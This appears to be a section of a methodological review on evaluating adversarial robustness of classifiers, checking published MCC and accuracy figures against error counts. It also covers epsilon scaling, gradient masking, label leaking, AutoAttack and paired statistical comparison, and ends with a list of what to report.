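Hossain and Moriano counted false alarms on benign frames alone and undetected attacks on malicious frames alone, but calculated MCC on a test set with both. Some of their counts and MCC values can't come from the same predictions. On the lights-on recordings, the decision tree missed 273 malicious frames both before the attack and under FGSM at ε = 1, while its false alarms rose from 1,737 to 2,025. These counts imply an MCC of about 0.93 under attack, but the published value is 0.117. The tree would have to miss about 94% of the malicious frames or flag about 70% of the benign ones to score that low.

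The neural network's results on the same recordings have a similar problem. Under FGSM it raised 462 false alarms and missed 1,665 frames at both values of ε, yet its published MCC is 0.819 at ε = 1 and 0.120 at ε = 5. The FGSM MCC values are therefore weak evidence about any of the models. The PGD values at ε = 5 are more credible, because they are within 0.17 of the MCC calculated from the counts on the four sets in the tables.

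The number of malicious frames also differs before and after the attack. The lights-off recordings contain 10,605 malicious frames, but the missed-frame rates under attack imply a total of about 6,390. The decision tree missed about 43% of malicious frames both before and after FGSM, so the drop in its missed frames from 4,590 to 2,799 reflects the smaller total rather than better detection.

The difference is largest for a fifth set, in which the malicious frames report a false maximum coolant temperature. This set has 88 malicious frames before the attack and 6 afterwards, so a single frame then changes the missed-frame rate by 17 percentage points. The neural network missed all 88 unaltered frames and all 6 altered ones. Hossain and Moriano describe the resulting attack success rate of 1.0 as a complete failure to detect altered malicious frames, but the attack could not have raised the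 missed-frame rate, which was already 100%.

For a sixth set, no altered malicious frames passed the validity checks, so the attacked test set contains only benign frames and MCC is undefined. Hossain and Moriano report F1 instead, saying that MCC is zero when there are no false negatives, but a detector with no false negatives can have an MCC close to 1. The reported F1 scores of 0.998 or higher must treat "benign" as the positive class, so they reflect only the low rate of false alarms.

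### Diabetic foot ulcers

*DFU-GCNet* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional network trained to distinguish ulcers from healthy skin in 224-by-224-pixel photographs. The network is much larger than the vehicle-network detector, with more than 600,000 weights in its final layers alone. The dataset has 543 healthy and 512 ulcerated skin patches, and 211 of them form the test set.

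Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the network with FGSM and with Gaussian noise. They published accuracy, MCC and the average recall of the two classes. Together with the class sizes, these figures determine the number of errors in each class:

| Change to the images | False alarms (of 109) | Missed ulcers (of 102) | Accuracy | 2 × accuracy − 1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.9716 | 0.9432 | 0.9437 |
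| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 2 | 6 | 0.9621 | 0.9242 | 0.9247 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 4 | 7 | 0.9479 | 0.8958 | 0.8959 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 0.9668 | 0.9336 | 0.9347 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.70 | 14 | 1 | 0.9289 | 0.8578 | 0.8648 |

Under FGSM, the balanced-case formula reproduces MCC to within 0.001, so MCC adds almost no information beyond the accuracy and the class sizes.

FGSM added two errors at ε = 0.02 and five at ε = 0.03. The Wilson interval for accuracy at ε = 0.03 runs from 91% to 97%. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to the network's global context attention, a component that relates each part of the image to the rest. The FGSM results alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because a stronger attack such as PGD might cause many more errors.

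FGSM at ε = 0.03 increased both kinds of error, raising missed ulcers from 5 to 7, whereas the stronger noise raised false alarms from 1 to 14 and reduced missed ulcers from 5 to 1. Accuracy and MCC do not reflect this difference. Both were lower under the stronger noise than under FGSM, although a missed ulcer may be much worse than a false alarm for a screening tool.

### Modified sites in RNA

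In *2OMe-LM*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) predict whether the middle position of a 41-letter stretch of RNA carries a chemical change called 2′-O-methylation. Their classifier combines two numerical encodings of the sequence, one from a language model trained on more than two million RNA sequences. The balanced test set has about 3,200 sequences.

Liu and colleagues used the "fast gradient method". This name usually refers to a single step along the gradient itself:

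δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

This method uses ε to limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while FGSM uses it to limit the largest entry, so the same ε allows different changes. Liu and colleagues don't list ε in their results table, so their results can't be compared with those of an FGSM attack of known size.

RNA letters can't change by a small amount, so a gradient attack has to alter the numbers that encode them. The altered encoding may not correspond to any real sequence.

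| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | 2 × accuracy − 1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.898 | 0.993 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.811 |
| After the attack | 0.882 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.785 |

MCC is slightly higher than the formula predicts because the classifier misses modified sites much more often than it wrongly flags unmodified ones. Before the attack, it missed about 20% of the modified sites and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the unmodified ones. Afterwards, it missed 22% and wrongly flagged 1.8%, so false positives roughly tripled. The published precision and recall imply an MCC of about 0.78 after the attack, slightly below the published 0.785.

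Liu and colleagues describe the classifier as robust because every score changed by less than 5%. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 1.8% and MCC by 3.2%. The larger percentage drop in MCC comes mainly from its different scale and isn't evidence of additional damage.

### Studies that omit MCC under attack

Some researchers report MCC on unaltered data but not under attack. In *QUPID*, Ngo, Jeter and colleagues (2026) used a network that includes simulated quantum circuits to classify normal operation, faults and intrusions in a small power grid. Because anomalies are rare, they report seven scores on unaltered data, including MCC, but they report only accuracy under attack. A version of their network with added noise was about 81% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.05 and 70% at ε = 0.1. The best competing models were about 10 and 5 points lower. Because the six classes differ in size, accuracy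 alone doesn't show whether the network still detected the rare ones.

In *ADS Guard*, Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026) attacked five types of network that use sensor readings to infer whether a room is occupied. They measured accuracy, F1, precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve (how well the predicted probabilities rank the two classes), but not MCC. One of their three datasets is highly imbalanced, and their main comparison under attack on that dataset uses only accuracy.

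The choice of score can also change the ranking of two models that perform similarly. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compares a convolutional network with an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, the LSTM has the higher accuracy (51.3% against 49.5%), but the convolutional network has the higher F1 (48.7% against 48.1%). These differences are too small to clearly favour either model, and these scores alone don't determine which has the higher MCC.

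When a study gives error counts, readers can calculate MCC. *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems* describes an LSTM whose accuracy fell from 99.80% to 95.15% under FGSM at ε = 0.02. After adversarial training, the LSTM correctly classified all 405 normal records and 87 of the 90 anomalies under attack, which gives an accuracy of 99.39% and an MCC of 0.98. If the original LSTM was tested on the same 495 records, it made 24 errors, and its MCC under attack was between 0.83 and 0.86, however the errors were split between the two classes. In that case, the attack lowered MCC more than accuracy, but both scores under attack were higher after adversarial training.

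### Where MCC changed the verdict or the ranking

MCC made the clearest difference in the vehicle network. The table below uses the false alarms and missed frames on the lights-on recordings under PGD at ε = 5. The calculated scores assume about 331,000 benign frames, based on the published false-alarm rates.

| Model | False alarms | Missed frames (of 15,195) | Accuracy from the counts | MCC from the counts | Published MCC |
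|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,217 | 6,916 | 97.7% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Extra trees | 918 | 7,644 | 97.5% | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 1,665 | 14,075 | 95.5% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 3,173 | 14,186 | 95.0% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Decision tree | 4,497 | 14,433 | 94.5% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always "benign" | 0 | 15,195 | 95.6% | 0 | Not given |

The decision tree misses 95% of the malicious frames, and 86% of its alarms are false. Its MCC, close to zero, reflects this failure, while its accuracy alone makes it seem to work well. Comparing its accuracy with that of always answering "benign" would also have revealed the problem.

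The five models rank in the same order by accuracy and by MCC when both are calculated from the same counts, although MCC changes the assessment of the weakest models. On the lights-off recordings, the two metrics give different rankings. The random forest had slightly higher accuracy, with 6,422 errors to the decision tree's 6,588, but its published MCC was only 0.029, compared with 0.129 for the decision tree. The decision tree found about 290 of the malicious frames and the random forest only about 20, though neither detector would be useful in practice.

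In the foot-ulcer and RNA studies, MCC led to the same conclusion and ranking as accuracy. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared nine networks on unaltered images, and both scores put them in the same order. Both scores also gave the same order for the five RNA predictors that Liu and colleagues compared. Each group attacked only its own model, so neither study can show whether the two scores would rank the models differently under attack.

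Yumlembam and colleagues tested a detector of AI-generated images under six combinations of attack and ε. Accuracy and MCC rank the combinations in the same order, even though the detector's predictions are skewed toward one class.

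## When does a comparison of two classifiers at the same epsilon mislead?

A classifier that keeps 60% accuracy at ε = 0.1 may not be more robust than one that keeps 50%. The order may reverse at another ε, the same ε may allow different changes to each classifier's inputs, or one of the attacks may have failed. The difference may also come from chance in training or in the choice of test inputs. For small classifiers, most of these problems take little compute to check.

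### Accuracy curves that cross

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compares detectors of malicious traffic on 246,283 test records with 30 features each. One detector is an LSTM. The study calls another a CNN, although it consists of six fully connected layers.

| ε | "CNN", FGSM | LSTM, FGSM | "CNN", PGD | LSTM, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
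| 0 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 28.7% | 29.6% |

The LSTM is slightly ahead of the "CNN" on unaltered records, far behind at ε = 0.01, and ahead again at 0.05. By linear interpolation, the curves cross near ε = 0.043 under both attacks. An evaluator who tested only one of these ε values would choose the "CNN" at 0.01 but the LSTM at 0.05.

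Each input has a smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, and accuracy under the best possible attack is the share of inputs for which that change is larger than ε. Accuracy curves cross because the sizes of these changes are distributed differently for different classifiers. Suppose classifier A's smallest changes are 0.02 for half of the inputs and 0.20 for the other half, while classifier B's are all 0.10. At ε = 0.05, A is 50% accurate and B is 100% accurate. At ε = 0.15, A is still 50% accurate and B is always wrong.

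Some researchers reduce the curve to one number. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention the average or median smallest change as a common measure. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, propose the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over all values of ε up to a chosen maximum:

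RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

With a perfect attack, the index equals the average smallest change needed to cause an error, divided by ε_max, where any change above ε_max counts as ε_max. The ranking can therefore depend on the choice of ε_max. For ε_max = 0.1, A has an index of 0.60 and B has 1.00, but for ε_max = 0.2, A has 0.55 and B has 0.50. Two classifiers can also have similar indices when their curves cross. Under FGSM up to ε = 0.1, the "CNN" and the LSTM have indices of about 0.66 and 0.65, despite a gap of 10.5 points at ε = 0.01.

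The index does provide a useful check. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so neither accuracy under a competent attack nor its average should exceed clean accuracy. Rajhans and Khawarey's adversarially trained network for detecting malicious traffic has a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an index of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Either the calculation contains an error or the attacks made many records easier to classify.

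### The same ε on different scales

Standardising and min-max scaling, the two usual ways of scaling a column of tabular data, can turn the same ε into very different limits on how much an attack can change a value. Min-max scaling maps the column's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, so a single extreme value can increase the change that ε allows in the column's original units.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used records of nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. Their summary of the raw data shows what ε = 0.1 would allow under each method:

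| Column | Standardised | Min-max scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $836 | $3,950 |
| Revolving credit balance | $2,059 | $174,327 |
| Annual income | $6,164 | $870,658 |

The largest income in the data is $8.7 million, so the same ε allows a change in income 141 times as large after min-max scaling. Niewzwaag and colleagues used min-max scaling but removed implausible values first, so their actual limits are smaller than those in the last column.

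A small ε can also allow a larger change than it seems to. The intrusion study standardises its features, including the destination port, a number from 0 to 65,535 that identifies a network service. If ports were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be about 18,900, and ε = 0.01 would allow a shift of 189. Port 80, the usual port for web traffic, could become 269 or −109. The study describes this ε as 1% of the normalised feature range, but a standardised feature has no fixed range.

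Converting ε back to each column's original units shows how the perturbation limits differ between the classifiers. If two classifiers need different scaling, the evaluator can set the limits in original units and convert them separately for each classifier.

### Changes that no classifier should ignore

A comparison also loses its meaning if ε is large enough to change an input's true class. On MNIST with pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then exceed 11.35% accuracy, the share of the most common digit.

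The test data give a rough upper limit for a sensible ε. If two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart in L-infinity distance, the point halfway between them is a permitted perturbation of both, and any prediction there is wrong for at least one of them. An evaluator can therefore measure the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour in another class and count how many of these distances are below 2ε. A perturbation well below this limit may still change the true class, so people who know the data should also look at some of the attacked inputs.

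Attacks on tabular data can also produce impossible records. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven tabular datasets, with features scaled to [0, 1]. An attacked record was counted as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how columns normally vary together, exceeded a statistical threshold. At ε = 0.3, FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method turned nearly 100% of the records into outliers on two of the datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, had outlier rates of only 14% to 34% on Adult.

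PGD also altered about half of the columns that encode categories, where only 0 and 1 are valid. PGD's random start is a likelier cause than its projection, which He and colleagues credit. The random start moves every column, and clipping then undoes about half of the moves for values that start at 0 or 1.

Niewzwaag and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the gradient to zero for categorical columns and for every feature that an applicant could not plausibly change. FGSM and PGD could then alter only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and the share of available credit in use. This restriction matters as much as ε does. FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowered the area under the ROC curve to 0.78 in a preliminary test without the restriction, whereas the area for their neural network was 0.87 with it.

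He et al. warn against comparing attacks directly across models and datasets when each has a different best ε, and they chose one common value per attack for their later tests. On some datasets, the common value still produces almost nothing but outliers, so the outlier rate should be reported alongside accuracy.

### Gradients that mislead the attack

Two classifiers can make identical predictions on every input and still get different results under FGSM. The earlier logistic classifier with four inputs had a score of 0.85 and gave a wrong answer after FGSM with ε = 0.2. Multiplying all its weights by 100 leaves the decision boundary where it was but raises the score to 85. In 32-bit floating point, the probability of the positive class then rounds to exactly 1, so the input gradient is zero. The rescaled classifier looks robust only because FGSM leaves the input unchanged. PGD fails in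 the same way if it starts at the original input.

This is gradient masking. An attack that uses the gradient of the score instead of the loss succeeds at the same ε on both classifiers. Random search also succeeds at that ε on both, with about 55 of every 100,000 random points within the limit causing an error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence claimed to withstand. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the problem:

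- A one-step attack causes more errors than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients causes more errors than a white-box attack.
- Some inputs remain correctly classified even when the perturbation has no limit.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per input, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger ε does not cause many more errors.

The signs show that an attack has failed, but gradient masking is only one possible reason. In Rajhans and Khawarey's tests on phishing websites, accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 30% under FGSM and about 72% under PGD. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature at most 0.1 from its starting point. The evaluator should repeat such a test with enough steps before attributing the result to the network.

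Passing all five checks does not rule out masking either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They concluded that the five signs do not cover every case and should not be treated as a sufficient test.

The repair depends on the cause. Rounding pixels to a few grey levels, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around such a step by running it normally in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When the step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can pass the gradient through unchanged. For a network that transforms its input at random, they average the gradient over many random draws. Hummel and colleagues did not test their rounding defence on MNIST against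 an attack of this kind. They rounded images that PGD had already altered, so their results are little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the rounding.

### Attacked inputs that reveal their label

Higher accuracy under attack than on clean inputs may indicate label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the classifier is right on an input when the attack used the true label but wrong on the same input when the attack did not use it.

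Label leaking appeared in ImageNet networks. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε. When training and testing both used a one-step attack that ignores the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked images. When re-examined, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network also showed leaking, but the effect was small compared with the errors the attack caused, which explains why nobody had noticed it.

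The credit-scoring results show a similar pattern. The main tables have columns headed "Training Set" and "Test Set", which name the type of input in each phase, so every score comes from test records. These are the results for a network with three hidden layers of 150 units, with MCC calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Training | Test records | Accuracy | Defaults found | Repaid loans recognised | MCC |
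|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 81.5% | 77.3% | 82.5% | 0.52 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 80.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 0.46 |
| With FGSM records | Unaltered | 84.8% | 68.4% | 88.8% | 0.55 |
| With FGSM records | FGSM | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.8% | 0.67 |

After training with FGSM records, the network found more defaults under attack than without it. The attack was meant to make defaults look like repaid loans, and the unchanged results for repaid loans imply that it altered only the defaults. A network that recognises the typical shift in income or debt can therefore identify the record as a default. Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the trained model learns to recognise a shift of fixed size.

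Their logistic regression results show a second problem. If an attacker uses a linear model's own gradient to push defaults towards "repaid", every attacked score moves in that direction, so the model cannot find more defaults than before. Yet the FGSM-trained logistic regression found 86.8% of defaults under attack, up from 71.0% without it, so the attack cannot have used that model's gradient. The test records probably came from an attack on the ordinarily trained model, which would make this a transfer attack.

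Most of the FGSM-trained neural network's apparent advantage disappears under DeepFool, an attack that makes changes of varying size. The FGSM-trained network found only 62.9% of the defaults, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary one. It is still more accurate, at 83.7% compared with 81.0%, but the MCC values are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.51.

An evaluator can test for leaking by recomputing the attack against the model under test, using that model's predicted labels. The evaluator can also apply the same shift to repaid loans. People who will repay may also overstate their income, and a model that treats the shift itself as evidence of default would reject them.

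### Trees and networks under different attacks

The intrusion study also tested a random forest, whose accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.01, while the "CNN" kept 95.5%. A forest has no useful gradient, so the study computed the perturbations on the "CNN" and gave the altered records to the forest. The forest therefore faced a transfer attack, while the "CNN" faced a white-box attack.

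A low score under a transfer attack is still conclusive evidence that the forest is vulnerable on those records. The transferred changes are within the limit, so the forest's accuracy under the best attack is at most 26.8%. A high score would have been much weaker evidence of robustness, as with the tree models in Hossain and Moriano's vehicle study.

The reason for the collapse is less certain. According to the study, the cause is the abrupt thresholds of decision trees. Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set, and a classifier that labelled everything benign would have a weighted F1 score of 0.114, close to the forest's 0.116. This suggests that nearly all predictions fell in one class, in which case MCC would be close to zero. However, the study also reports that benign classification essentially failed, which is inconsistent with labelling nearly everything benign. Only the confusion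 matrix could resolve this.

The direction of the perturbation may also have mattered little. The forest's inputs included timestamps and encoded flow identifiers, and FGSM moved nearly every feature by the same amount, probably to values that never occur in real traffic. A forest that relied on exact values in such columns could fail under any small shift. The study also tested random noise and rated the forest unsuitable under it, but gave no accuracy figures for that test.

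For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can give every model the same set of transferred inputs and also attack each model with the best method available for it. For a single decision tree, the evaluator can find the exact size of the smallest harmful change. Each end point of the tree covers a box of feature values, and the distance to a box is the largest change that any one feature needs to enter it. The smallest harmful change is the distance to the nearest box with a wrong label. Large forests have too many combinations of boxes for this simple search, but some attacks need only a model's predictions. One such attack, HopSkipJump, described by He and colleagues, starts from a misclassified input and moves it closer to the original.

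### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack reduces the differences that arise when researchers choose their own attack settings. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD with automatic step sizes, which raises cross-entropy.
- The same method with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant.
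- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks, because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the images, between 20% and 60% of the images survive both. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. The second loss would also expose the masking in a multi-class version of the example with enlarged weights, but it needs at least three classes. For a two-class model, an evaluator can attack the difference between the two scores instead.

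AutoAttack's settings stay fixed across datasets and models, which makes results easier to compare but does not guarantee that the attack is strong enough. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard based on more than 120 defended models, which lists the best known robust accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result. It also proposes replacing AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one assembled automatically.

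Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that standard attacks with default settings are insufficient for testing a new defence, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defences. They advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, ask why existing attacks might fail against it, and design an attack that overcomes the problem. They consider tests without such adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". For two ordinary small networks, AutoAttack or a well-tuned PGD may be enough. If only one network has a defence, the comparison also needs an attack adapted to that defence.

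Carlini and colleagues also recommend stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes in advance. Otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that a classifier is robust. These limits also apply to critics. A successful attack outside them may reveal a practical weakness, but it does not disprove the original claim.

### Differences due to chance

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, face the same PGD attack on the records of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients:

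| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 53 | 7 | 17 | 23 |
| Healthy | 75 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

A is right on 140 records (70%) and B on 154 (77%). Their separate 95% intervals, 63% to 76% and 71% to 82%, overlap, but this doesn't show that the difference is due to chance, because the intervals don't account for both classifiers being tested on the same records and getting many of the same ones wrong.

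McNemar's test uses only the 38 records on which exactly one classifier was right. B was right on 26 of them and A on 12. If the two were equally accurate, we would expect each to be right on about half, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.4% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.034, which is moderate evidence that B is more accurate under this attack.

A's MCC is 0.41 and B's is 0.55. To get an interval for the difference, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap, which keeps both classifiers' predictions with each record it draws and computes the difference in MCC on every sample.

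Applying Itaya and colleagues' sensitivity method to the difference gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.26, and the bootstrap should give a similar one. Treating the two sets of predictions as independent would give a wider interval, from −0.03 to 0.31, which includes zero.

Both methods compare two particular trained networks. A claim about two designs also has to allow for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A large test set doesn't remove the variation between seeds. In the intrusion study, with 246,283 test records, the LSTM's lead of 1.8 points at ε = 0.1 is about 13 times its standard error, if the records are independent. But the study used a single seed, so another training run might put the other classifier ahead.

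Even a comparison based on a few training runs may mislead. Rajhans and Khawarey report averages over three seeds, without the spread. If two designs do not differ and three networks of each are trained, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between the designs. In two of these, every network of one design beats every network of the other, so this would happen by chance 10% of the time. With five networks of each design, it would happen 0.8% of the time.

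### What to report

- **Models:** the architecture, training method and number of training runs, with the spread of results between runs.
- **Permitted changes:** ε in original units, the scaling and valid range of each input, and the features that the attacker may alter.
- **Attack:** the label it used, the model that supplied the gradients, and the number and size of steps, starting points and restarts.
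- **Accuracy curve:** results from ε = 0 up to a value at which the attack succeeds on nearly every input.
- **Controls:** random noise of the same size, an attack without gradients, and an adaptive attack on any defence.
- **Scores:** the confusion matrix before and after the attack for the same inputs, with accuracy, MCC and their intervals.
- **Comparison:** the number of inputs in each class that only one of the two classifiers got right, and a paired interval for the difference in MCC.
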